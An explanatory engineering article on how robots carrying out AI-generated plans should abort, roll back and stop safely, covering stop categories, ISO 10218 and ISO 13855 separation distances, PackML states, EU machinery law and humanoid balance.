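# Abort, rollback and safe stop for robots that carry out AI-written plans

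## What abort, rollback and safe stop mean for a robot

A robot may have to give up a job partway through, for example because its gripper slips, a person walks into the work area, the network drops, or the operator changes their mind. An abort ends an action before it reaches its goal. A rollback returns the robot, and where possible the things around it, to an earlier state. A safe stop brings the robot into a condition in which it can stay without unacceptable risk, and keeps it there until a defined release.

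All of these ideas are older than AI-controlled robots. They are harder to apply now because a learned model, called an AI planner, increasingly chooses the robot's actions on the spot, so no engineer has looked at the sequence before the robot starts it.

### From an instruction to a movement

Some AI planners turn an instruction into a list of steps, each of which calls a ready-made skill such as "grasp" or "drive to". Others write a program for the robot to run. A third kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion, without a written list of steps. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the usual division of labour, in which the planner issues a skill, a waypoint or a trajectory and a lower-level controller carries it out over time. Cancelling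 the plan therefore does not by itself determine what the controller does with a movement already under way.

Language models can now do a fair amount of this work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and set them ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and played the toy piano perfectly. But no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The success count doesn't show where the other 85 dishes were when the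 episodes ended, which is the first thing people would want to know in a real kitchen.

### The terms, and how they differ

Suppose a mobile arm (a robot arm on a wheeled base) has been told to carry a pan of boiling water from the hob to the sink and empty it. Someone cancels the job when the robot is halfway across the kitchen. An abort means only that the robot ends the job, and the term doesn't specify what happens to the pan.

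A retry runs the same action again. It is harmless only if the failed attempt left things much as they were. A robot trying to grasp a pan can close its fingers again if they missed the handle, but not if they pushed the pan half off the hob. With an AI planner, the retry may not be the same action. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of software agents, that the model generates its request afresh each time, so the second request can differ from the first in content and form.

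Rollback here means putting the pan back on the hob. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse. If water has spilled on the floor, the robot can mop it up and someone can boil another pan. This may look like a rollback because the floor is dry again, but someone may have slipped in the meantime.

Whether a state is safe depends on the machine and its situation. A robot that was carrying a pan is in a safe state once the pan is on the hob, the gripper is open and the arm is folded away. If it stops in a doorway with the pan at the height of a child's face, it is motionless but not safe. A safe stop therefore requires the robot to reach a safe state and stay there until someone with the authority releases it.

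For self-driving cars, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a human driver or the automated system brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot continue. Where and how the vehicle should stop depends on the situation. In an example from Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might instead stop immediately.

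In SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, the minimal risk condition varies with how badly the automated system has failed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an objection: if the condition is whatever a damaged system can still manage, the system always reaches it, and the requirement rules nothing out. The same problem applies to robots generally. The proposed fix is to distinguish the condition the system can attain from the one it is expected to reach. Suppose a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in a traffic lane may be the best it can do. But the steering works and the road is open, so the system is still expected to reach the shoulder, and by stopping in the lane it has failed. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, it may be impossible for any driver,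 human or automated, to get the car to the shoulder, and stopping in the lane can then satisfy both conditions.

The same test applies to the pan. "The arm stopped where it was" describes what the arm did. Whether that was a safe stop depends on what a working control system should have achieved with the same arm in the same kitchen.

### What "canceled" leaves open

Robot software has a vocabulary of its own for ending actions, and it is easy to read too much into it. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for building robots, treats a long-running job as an "action". A client program sends a goal, and a server program carries it out, sends progress reports and returns a result. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019), in *Actions*, the design document for this part of ROS 2, give each accepted goal six possible states:

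| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The goal is waiting for the server to start on it |
| Executing | The server is carrying the goal out |
| Canceling | The client has asked for cancellation and the server has agreed |
| Succeeded | The server achieved the goal |
| Aborted | The server ended the goal without an outside request |
| Canceled | The goal ended after a client's request |

"Aborted" and "canceled" therefore record who ended the action. Neither records the condition of the robot.

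Suppose the planner cancels the "carry pan" goal during the drive. The server may reject the request. If it accepts, the goal moves to canceling, a state that Biggs and colleagues provide for whatever clean-up the developer has defined. A careful developer would have the robot put the pan down somewhere, but a hurried one might only stop the wheels and return, leaving the arm holding the boiling water. The client receives the same final status either way. A planner that takes "canceled" to mean "back where it was" may next send the arm to open a door while it is still holding the pan.

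Developers choose the fields of the result message, so they can include the missing information, but they don't have to. The design document's example is a dishwashing action whose result has a single field, the number of dishes cleaned. It has no field for a dish that is still in the gripper when the cancellation arrives.

A cancel request is not a substitute for an emergency stop, because the server can reject it and the design sets no deadline for the clean-up. The European Union's Machinery Regulation is stricter, and allows nothing to prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to CE Check's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

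### Why a half-finished action is a new state

Some of the confusion comes from databases, where an abort includes a rollback. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray described a transaction as a group of operations that turns one consistent state into another and is atomic. Either all the operations take effect and the transaction commits, or none of the effects survive and the transaction aborts. If a bank transfer fails after debiting the first account, the database restores the old balance from its records, and no other transaction reads the intermediate state.

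Gray also distinguished protected actions, such as ordinary database operations, which the system can and must undo, from real actions, which nobody can undo once they have happened. His examples of real actions involved cash dispensers and airplane wings. In an interview with the magazine Dr. Dobb's, he added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. The only remedy for a real action is compensation, which software engineers later built into long-running transactions called sagas.

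A cash machine can leave its one irreversible act, handing over the notes, until everything else has gone through. A robot arm mostly can't, because nearly every step it takes is a real action in Gray's sense. The steps also take time, so the arm can get stuck partway through one. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an article for industrial automation engineers, likewise says that physical actions are not atomic and that stopping midway can create risks of its own. The pan is fairly safe on the hob and safer still when empty in the sink. It is less safe in mid-air over the kitchen floor, which was only meant to be a temporary position between the two.

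Gray also advises building reliable computers from modules that either work correctly or detect their own failure and do nothing. This advice runs into the same difficulty, because a disk drive can do nothing without causing harm, but if a robot does nothing while holding a load, the load may fall.

Restoring an earlier state may not fix a failure even in software, where nothing physical has to be undone. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of software agents and found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model did the annotation. The sample contains only failures, so the figures don't measure how often agents recover. They do suggest that reversing a robot's movements may not be enough. If the arm carries the pan back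 to the hob but the planner still uses the incorrect information that caused the error, the robot will make the same mistake again.

### The pan, step by step

The effect of each kind of stop depends on the hardware. In this example, the hob is off, and brakes lock the robot's wheels and arm joints when it loses power, but the gripper needs power to keep its grip.

| Step | If the power goes | Rollback available | Right safe stop |
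|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grasp the handle | The fingers go slack; the pan stays on the hob | Full: open the fingers and back away | Open the fingers, move the arm clear, stop |
| 2. Lift the pan | The pan drops onto the hob and may tip | Full: lower it again | Lower it if the hob is still clear; otherwise hold it level under power |
| 3. Drive to the sink | The wheels lock, water slops over the rim, the pan falls to the floor | Partial: drive back, if the way and the hob are still clear | Slow gently, keep the pan level under power, set it on the nearest free heatproof surface |
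| 4. Pour (**point of no return**: the first water crosses the rim) | The pan falls, into the sink at best | None for the water already poured | Finish the pour if the sink is clear; if someone's hand is in it, tilt the pan level and hold |
| 5. Release the pan | The pan drops if nothing is supporting it yet; it is empty but hot | The arm can pick up the pan; the water is gone | Set the pan down, open the fingers, move clear |

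Cutting the power is nearly harmless during the grasp but bad at almost every point after it. This is a problem because cutting the power is the simplest thing a stop button can do. Machine standards sort stops into categories 0, 1 and 2 by how they handle power. A gripper that locks mechanically would change several rows of the table because the pan would stay in the hand. The makers of this arm would probably need something similar under the Machinery Regulation, since the points to which they must pay particular attention include that a piece held by the machine must not fall, even when the power supply fails.

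After the point of no return, a robot should carry on, though the usual instinct is to stop. Once water is going into an empty sink, finishing the pour is the quickest way to a safe state. An unplanned event can bring the point of no return earlier. If the robot spills water during the drive, the spill is as irreversible as the pour, and a full rollback is then impossible whatever the plan included.

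"Hold it level under power" also has a time limit, because the battery may run out before the water has cooled enough to be safe. Someone has to know which will happen first.

A rough calculation gives the hardest braking the robot can use while driving with the pan. When the pan decelerates steadily at a rate *a*, the water rises at the front wall by *r* × *a* / *g*, where *r* is the pan's radius and *g* is gravity. With a radius of 12 cm and 3 cm between the water and the rim, water spills if the deceleration exceeds about 2.5 m/s². Sudden braking also makes the water swing, and the first wave can rise about twice as high, so the practical limit is nearer 1.2 m/s². At that limit, a robot moving at 1 m/s, a slow walk, needs about 0.4 metres and 0.8 seconds to stop.

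That leaves little time to decide whether to stop. The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, on language models that drive robots, lists the long delay between commands as a remaining limitation, caused partly by slow reasoning and limited internet speeds. If a model took five seconds to decide to brake, this robot would first roll five metres, farther than most kitchens allow. Something faster than the planner has to trigger the stop, and the robot must already be moving slowly enough for a gentle stop to work.

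### What a recovery requirement has to state

A recovery path is the full response to one kind of failure, from the event that sets it off to the final state, including who may restart the machine. "The robot shall stop safely" is not yet a requirement for one, because it leaves every hard choice open. A complete requirement has seven parts. Here they are for a person stepping into the robot's way during the drive, with figures chosen for illustration:

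- Trigger: a person comes within 2.5 metres of the pan. The distance allows for the person walking towards the robot while it brakes.
- Detector: a laser scanner on the base, with a note of what it cannot see, such as someone behind a kitchen island.
- Time allowed: 0.2 seconds from detection to braking, then 0.8 seconds to a standstill.
- Response: brake at no more than 1.2 m/s², keep the pan level, keep the gripper powered. Once the person has moved away, carry the pan at a crawl to the nearest free heatproof surface.
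- Final state: pan on that surface, gripper open, arm clear, base stationary.
- Restart: only by a person who has looked at the pan and the floor. The AI planner may ask for a restart but may not carry one out.
- If the response itself fails, because the grip is slipping, say, or no surface is free: sound an alarm and lower the pan to the floor.

Several of these parts have counterparts in the Machinery Regulation. An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and releasing the stop device may permit a restart but must not cause one. After other stops, machines in automatic mode may restart by themselves if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time.

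Withdrawn authorization is an easy trigger to forget because nothing has gone wrong. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes it from a fault or a hazard, since a robot can lose permission to perform an action that is still safe. An operator who changes their mind about the pan also needs a recovery path, and Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator and who approved the robot's way out of the action.

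### Settling it before the plan runs

All seven parts have to be decided before the robot begins the plan because, by the arithmetic above, there is no time to work them out during the emergency. The good options also need preparation. For example, somebody has to keep a heatproof surface free halfway to the sink, and the robot must already be driving slowly to be able to stop within half a metre.

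The planner itself may also have gone wrong, which would make it a poor judge of what to do next. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These were software agents, but a robot's planner is often the same kind of model.

Regulators and standards bodies take a similar approach. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment, and the machine may not alter its own settings, even while learning, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. BSI (2023) defines abort criteria for trials of automated vehicles as conditions, set through risk assessment, that require testers to end a run or not to begin it. Not beginning is easier than stopping partway, so a plan containing a step for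 which nobody has worked out a recovery path should be refused before the robot starts.

Engineers can attach the requirement to a skill, such as carrying hot liquid, so that it applies to any plan that uses that skill. This avoids the need to see each plan in advance, which would defeat the purpose of having an AI planner.

The first of two serious objections is that nobody can list all the cases. The carmakers' experience supports this. ISO (2024), the international standard on the manoeuvres that bring an automated car to a minimal risk condition, leaves out how to detect failures and how to decide to begin such a manoeuvre, on the grounds that the possible causes are numerous and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. A household robot that takes open-ended instructions will meet a wider range of problems than a car does. Part of the answer is to sort cases by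 the robot's state instead of by what went wrong. The arm is either holding the pan or it isn't, and each of those states can have its own safe stop. This makes the list much shorter, but the robot has to detect which state it is in, and a robot with a broken sensor may not be able to.

The other objection is that good models recover without instructions, so a written rule would be redundant at best and at worst would block a better improvisation. Anthropic, the AI company, found in its own robot tests that newer models are substantially better at adjusting their strategies, and VLAs can also learn some recovery behaviour. The objection may well prove right for many everyday failures, but it is hard to tell from the usual scores. Of the 64 benchmarks in the survey by Chen and colleagues, only three explicitly assess whether a system can verify the outcome of its own action, so a rising success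 rate may reflect better recovery or just fewer mistakes. The pour-over coffee task from Artificial Analysis is about the closest of these tests to the boiling pan. A run succeeds if at least 150 ml of water goes through the dripper and the robot spills no more than 5%. That criterion measures careful pouring, and a model could meet it every time without ever having to stop mid-pour.

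## Stop functions on factory robot arms

Long before AI planners existed, engineers worked out how a factory robot should stop. Conditions were favourable because the arm has a fixed base, the employer can fence it off, and only working adults come near it. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of part 1 of the international robot standard ISO 10218, applies only to workplaces of this kind and excludes household, medical and space robots, among others. Brakes can hold a factory arm in place when someone cuts its power, whereas a humanoid may fall over.

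### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. These stops apply, for example, to an arm that picks a 12 kg casting off a conveyor with suction cups and swings it into a machine tool.

| Category | While the arm is stopping | Once it has stopped | Effect on the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
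| 0 | The motors lose power at once and the brakes clamp the joints | Power off | The arm may leave its path |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control | Power off, brakes on | The arm keeps to its path |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control | Power on, motors holding the arm still | The arm keeps to its path and can resume quickly |

Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. The arm may stray from its path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, regardless of the others, according to a robot glossary on ManualsLib. A casting held by the arm could then hit the frame of the machine tool. Category 1 avoids this, but it needs the motors and their control to keep working for another fraction of a second. Category 0 is the fallback if they don't. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a guide from a maker of motors and drives, gives category 0 priority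 for this kind of stop and leaves the choice of category to a risk evaluation of the machine.

The gripper is an actuator too. Whether its suction pump stops with the motors depends on how the integrator (the company that fits the tools and installs the robot) wired it. A category 1 stop therefore does not by itself show whether the arm is still holding the casting.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

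A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button when they see something going wrong. A protective stop starts automatically when a light curtain or laser scanner detects someone entering the area. A normal stop is for routine occasions, such as the end of a shift.

Manufacturers can assign different categories to stops with the same purpose. On Universal Robots arms, the emergency stop is category 1 and the protective stop is category 2, so after a protective stop the drives stay on while the robot checks that it stays still. It can then resume automatically or wait for a manual reset. An ABB manual, ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, lists category 0 and category 1 as options for both stops. An AI planner that receives only the message "protective stop" therefore can't tell whether the arm still has power.

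The ABB manual also warns against using the emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

The previous edition, from 2011, had no normal stop function, although EU law already required one. The new edition adds one. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, one aim is to discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday shutdowns. The normal stop should also be safe in itself; for example, it should not accidentally release the load.

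For the arm with the casting, the main requirement is that the gripper keep its hold during a stop. If the stop shuts off the suction pump, the casting falls. The integrator could keep the pump running, fit a valve that traps the vacuum, or choose a gripper held closed by springs. The arm could also put the casting down before it stops. This is the best choice before a weekend, because trapped vacuum slowly leaks away.

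KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), an article from a German body for occupational safety standards, describes new requirements for unintended stops caused by power loss, particularly where gravity could then move the arm. Where safety depends on the arm holding its position, a safety function has to check that it can. Users must also be able to lock the arm in place when it has no power.

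The new edition also changes the reliability required of safety functions, which engineers rate by performance level (PL), from a to e. At PL d, the average rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours of operation, and at PL c it is below three. The 2011 edition required PL d for safety functions in general. The new one lists a default for each function and lets a designer depart from it after a fuller risk assessment. The default is PL d for the protective stop and only PL c for the emergency stop. The stricter default makes sense for the protective stop because a worker who steps through a light curtain ten times a shift relies on that stop every time, while the emergency stop is a backup that may go unused for months.

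### How far away a person has to be

Suppose the tool at the end of the arm is moving at 1.5 m/s when someone walks into the area. The tool travels 0.15 metres during the 0.1 seconds the system takes to react. It then brakes at 5 m/s², travelling another 0.225 metres in 0.3 seconds. That makes 0.375 metres in 0.4 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 metres in the same time, so if the person and the tool are moving straight towards each other, the gap shrinks by just over a metre before the arm stops.

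ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, is built on the same reasoning. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the current edition, from 2024:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*

*S* is the separation distance in millimetres, which may not be less than 100. *K* is the speed of the approaching person, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. The designer may use the lower speed when the higher one gives a distance above 500 mm. *T* is the total time from detection to standstill, including a tolerance. *DDS* allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them, and *Z* allows for factors such as measurement error and worn brakes. In the example, *K* × *T* is 1,600 × 0.4, or 640 mm.

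The additions can be as large as that product. The allowance for two-hand controls without a cover rose from 250 to 550 mm in the draft, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*.

This formula suits a fixed light curtain. It leaves out the 0.375 metres the tool travels before it stops, so the designer has to draw the danger zone around everything the arm can reach over that distance. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, likewise includes in a robot's restricted space the distance it can still travel after a limiting device triggers.

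If the hazard itself moves around, there may be no fixed zone to measure from. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Slovenian edition of ISO 13855, lists among the main changes a dynamic separation distance for mobile applications in which nobody knows which way a person will approach. It adds a term, *SM*, for the movement of the hazard:

*SM* = *v* × *T* − (*d*/2) × *tm*² + (*a*/2) × *ts*²

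Here *v* is the starting speed, *d* the braking rate, *tm* the braking time, *a* any acceleration before braking starts, and *ts* the reaction time of the safety system. If *a* is zero, *SM* is 600 − 225, or 375 mm, the same as the distance above. The required separation is then 1,015 mm plus *DDS* and *Z*.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. The table uses the basic physics of the example, without *DDS* and *Z*:

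| Situation | Time to stop | Tool travels | Person walks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s, 0.1 s reaction | 0.15 s | 0.03 m | 0.24 m | 0.27 m |
| 1.5 m/s, 0.1 s reaction | 0.40 s | 0.375 m | 0.64 m | 1.02 m |
| 1.5 m/s, accelerating at 5 m/s² during the reaction | 0.50 s | 0.575 m | 0.80 m | 1.38 m |
| 1.5 m/s, 1 s reaction | 1.30 s | 1.725 m | 2.08 m | 3.81 m |

The slowest speed in the table is the maximum that ISO 10218-2 sets for the reduced-speed function. The row with the accelerating arm matters for AI planners because a designer can check whether a fixed program speeds up the arm near the entrance, but can't check a movement that a model has yet to choose. The arm's load and reach also affect how quickly it stops. Pilz notes that anyone who measures *T* must use the highest of ten measurements, but ten measurements of one programmed movement may not cover the movements that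 a planner generates. The safety functions in ISO 10218-1 that limit stopping time and stopping distance suit an AI planner better, because they hold the arm to a limit whichever movement the planner chooses.

### Why the AI planner has no part in the stop

An AI planner is usually too slow to trigger the stop, as with the pan of boiling water. In the table, even a one-second reaction time increases the distance to almost four metres. With a faster model, the manufacturer would still have to prove that the stop is reliable. To claim PL d for a protective stop, it has to show how often the scanner, wiring, logic and drives could fail dangerously. Engineers have such figures for relays and safety controllers, but it is hard to see where they would get one for a neural network that has to judge from a camera image whether the shape behind a pallet is a person.

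Designers give the stop a separate safety channel. In a typical layout, two lines run from a scanner to a safety controller, which stops the arm if either line goes dead or their signals differ. The controller can cut the motor power by two independent routes, so that one stuck switch can't keep the arm moving. In a category 1 stop, the ordinary motion control does the braking, while the safety controller monitors the arm and cuts the power early if the arm isn't slowing as it should.

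The AI planner sends its commands to the ordinary motion control and has no connection to the safety inputs. According to the ABB manual, emergency and protective stops use dedicated inputs or safety protocols. The OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for industry, notes that even the 2011 edition required a protective stop to which users could connect external devices. The planner also can't override a stop, because the stop function takes priority over any start command, as Kollmorgen explains.

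The separation fails if the planner can change the safety settings. Under the draft KAN describes, changing these settings and starting or stopping the robot generally need stronger protection against intruders than other control functions. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from the settings, to detect any changes since the last inspection. An AI planner with access to the plant network is one more reason to take both precautions.

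Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that industrial safety standards were written for arms whose paths engineers could map and whose risk they could contain with a cage or a laser tripwire. When an AI plans the path, engineers have no such map, but the cage is still there, and the limits on speed, reach and stopping distance apply to any path inside it. The criticism carries more weight for robots that work outside a cage.

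Even inside the cage, the safety channel covers only what its sensors can detect. A scanner can detect a person near the arm, but not an upside-down casting or a planner command that would push the casting against the machine tool's closed door.

### What a correct stop can leave behind

Even if the protective stop works as designed and the arm comes to rest in 0.4 seconds without touching anyone, the gripper may drop the casting. OSHA's list of robot hazards includes parts that a gripper releases and arms that drop when a hydraulic line loses pressure.

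If a welding arm stops halfway along a seam, the metal cools and the joint is incomplete. Rollback is impossible, so the compensation is to grind out the bad section and weld it again. Someone has to know that the seam needs this, because if the arm carries on from where it stopped, the weld may look finished but be weak in the middle.

A stop that locks the arm's joints can also keep a person trapped. In one accident in the OSHA manual, a worker entered the area during automatic operation, and the back of the arm pinned the worker against a post. OSHA lists inadequate fencing and a badly placed post as possible causes. Freeing someone in that position requires moving the arm a short way in the right direction. ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which covers complete robot cells, includes preventing trapping as part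 of cell layout. Designers can prevent much of this trapping by leaving enough space between the arm and the nearest post.

Restarting can be dangerous even after a successful stop. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent its signal again, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. An AI planner may use scene data from before the stop, and it may keep issuing movements if it receives no signal that the arm has stopped. Kollmorgen recommends that the stop function report its status to the control logic where applicable. This nearly always applies with an AI planner, which should also have to check the scene again before it proposes another move.

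### When the robot loses permission

All the stops described so far respond to a danger, a fault or the end of a shift. A robot can also lose its permission to continue, which Gill-Lakhowal separates from faults and hazards. Suppose the welding arm is halfway along a seam when the quality department discovers that the steel has the wrong certificate and withdraws its approval for the batch. Nobody is near the arm and everything works, so neither the protective stop nor the fault logic triggers.

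If permission is withdrawn while a robot arm is partway through a seam, an emergency stop would leave the seam half finished, and letting the arm finish the whole batch would make the withdrawal meaningless. It may be sensible to finish the seam, which takes eight seconds, and then move to a rest position, but the arm would spend those eight seconds working without its original permission. Gill-Lakhowal says automation teams must define approved exit states beforehand. The exit then has its own permission, separate from the original one for the job. Gill-Lakhowal also wants a record of the authority the robot had throughout the action, which would show whether the eight seconds fell under the exit permission or under none.

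The exit needs a time limit, or it could take up most of the job. It should also not depend on the AI planner, since distrust of the planner may be the reason for the exit. A pre-written routine in the robot controller can carry out the exit instead.

Treating every withdrawal as a protective stop would be simpler because it leaves one fewer recovery path to design. This is probably the right choice for an arm moving empty between two stations. A special exit is useful for steps where stopping halfway does damage, such as welding, or leaves the robot holding something heavy. An integrator can list those steps and write exits only for them.

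### Exits that PackML and ISA-88 may already provide

Many plants can build on what they already have. Gill-Lakhowal names four places where an exit may already exist: PackML, ISA-88, safety functions and fail positions. A fail position is the one a valve or similar part takes when its supply fails. For example, a gripper whose valve fails closed may keep hold of a casting.

ISA-88 is a standard for batch production, such as making paint or medicines, and PackML applies similar ideas to packaging machines. Araiza-Illan (2019), in *PACKML2*, a talk on bringing PackML to ROS 2, describes it as a standard template of states, transitions and triggering events. Three of its commands are candidates for withdrawn permission:

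| PackML command | What the machine does | How it gets back to work | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Runs a holding routine, then waits | An "unhold" command resumes production | Permission will probably return soon |
| Stop | Runs a controlled stopping routine | A reset, then a new start | The job is over |
| Abort | Stops rapidly | Someone clears the fault, then resets and starts again | There is a danger or serious fault |

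In PackML, "abort" means the most urgent kind of stop, which is narrower than its general meaning of ending an action early. The routine that runs between the command and the waiting state is useful for a robot because an engineer can use it to finish a seam or set down a casting, much as a ROS 2 developer can use the "canceling" state.

Gill-Lakhowal advises checking what the existing states cover. An engineer may have written the holding routine for a machine that has run out of labels, assuming that the arm would be empty. If a fault occurs during the stopping routine, the machine switches to aborting, and the abort routine may drop the casting that the stopping routine was lowering. "Unhold" was designed to resume production, so the controller must block it until permission is restored. An AI planner makes these gaps more likely because it may be in the middle of a sequence that didn't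 exist when the engineer wrote the routines. Gill-Lakhowal therefore recommends tests that withdraw permission at random moments.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, according to AIplusInfo's *introduction to robot safety standards*. Besides its rules on emergency stops and restarts, the Regulation requires a normal control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop. This control must take priority over the start controls, and once the hazardous functions have stopped, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators concerned. If the work requires a stop with the power left on, which corresponds to category 2, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

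The regulation requires an emergency stop to trigger certain protective movements where necessary, or to let someone trigger them, to help a person who is trapped. The stop must also be available in every operating mode, and it may back up other safeguards but not replace them.

Following ISO 10218 is voluntary, but it is the usual way to show that a robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU listed both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, which gives manufacturers who follow them a presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions specifies that this listing is under the old directive, which then had only four and a half months left to run. According to KAN's article, the final drafts also did not support some requirements of the new law, including those on self-developing AI in safety functions. A manufacturer could not have relied on those drafts to justify putting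 a learning model inside the safety channel.

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state, so the manufacturer still has to define one for an arm with a casting in its gripper. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It says technical redundancy may include backup or fail-safe plans, so these plans are optional.

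The act as adopted in 2024 applied these articles to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date in the 2024 text may no longer hold.

Articles 14 and 15 may never apply to many AI planners in factories. For machinery, the high-risk class mainly covers AI that performs a safety function, and the usual design keeps the planner out of those functions. The better an integrator separates the planner from the safety channel, the weaker the case for applying the two articles to the planner. The requirement to stop safely then comes from the machinery rules, which apply to the whole machine whether or not an AI model planned its movements.

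## Humanoids and drones, which fall when power is cut

Engineers can always fall back on cutting power to stop a factory arm, because its brakes then hold it roughly in place. Cutting power to a walking humanoid or a hovering drone would make it fall. These machines have to stay under control until they reach a position from which they can't fall, using whatever motors and sensors still work.

### Why a standing robot needs power

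A four-wheeled robot stays upright with its motors off because its centre of mass is above the area between its wheels. A humanoid is supported only by the area under and between its feet, and in the middle of a step it stands on just one foot. Its controller keeps it upright through active balance, shifting its weight and moving its feet with many small corrections every second.

A humanoid that starts to tip has little time to recover. In a simple model, the robot is a single mass at height *h* above its foot. If the mass is a horizontal distance *x* from the point of support, gravity accelerates it farther away at (*g*/*h*) × *x*. This distance grows exponentially, with a time constant *τ* = √(*h*/*g*), which is 0.3 seconds for a mass at 0.9 metres. A robot that starts at rest with its mass 1 cm off centre is almost 14 cm off a second later, about where its toes end. A controller much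 faster than the AI planner therefore keeps the robot balanced, and it has to keep running during a stop.

A walking robot needs at least one more well-placed step to stop. In the same model, a robot moving at speed *v* comes to rest only if it puts its foot at the capture point, a distance *v* × *τ* ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s that distance is 0.3 metres, well beyond the toes of its standing foot.

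A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, so a humanoid can no longer take a step to regain its balance. Its legs fold if the joints have no brakes, and it topples in one piece if brakes clamp them. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall with evenly distributed mass, starting from a lean of three degrees, hits the floor after about 1.4 seconds with its head moving at about 7 m/s.

Dropping a load can also unbalance the robot. Suppose a 70 kg robot holds a 23 kg box 40 cm in front of its own centre of mass. It has to lean back by about 10 cm to keep the combined weight over its feet. If the gripper opens in an emergency, the centre of mass suddenly shifts about 10 cm towards the heels, and the robot may fall backwards.

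A study group at the engineering association IEEE identified physical stability as the main safety problem for humanoids, MIT Technology Review reported in June 2025. The group argued that humanoids differ so much from industrial arms and existing mobile robots that they need their own standards. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a slide presentation by the group's chair, Aaron Prather, puts falling first among the safety concerns. It proposes that bodies such as ASTM, IEEE and NIST define how to measure stability, and that separate safety standards cover behaviour. Prather also recommends classifying robots by what they can do and where they work instead of by how they look. This matters for stopping because a robot with a head and two arms may be safe to switch off if it has a broad wheeled base.

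*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), the final report of the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, has a 26-page chapter on stability. The report is a proposal to the organisations that write standards, and a manufacturer can't certify a robot against it. The group wanted to coordinate those organisations' work, according to Oitzman's *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (2025).

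### What Digit does when someone comes near

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes the humanoid Digit, which moves bins in warehouses and factories. Earlier models of Digit had to work behind barriers. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists the safety features Agility added to one of these models, including a category 1 stop, an emergency stop button and a safety controller for functions at performance level d.

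Agility Robotics describes the emergency stop button as halting all movement immediately, which, taken literally, would make a walking robot fall. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, from heise online, gives a more workable description, in which the motors stay powered until the robot can stop gently without falling over.

If a controlled stop (category 1) fails on an arm, the fallback is to cut power immediately (category 0). On a humanoid, cutting power causes the fall that the controlled stop was meant to prevent. A humanoid's controlled stop therefore depends on its motors, joint sensors and balance controller, any of which may have failed. A separate safety controller can trigger the stop but can't carry it out alone.

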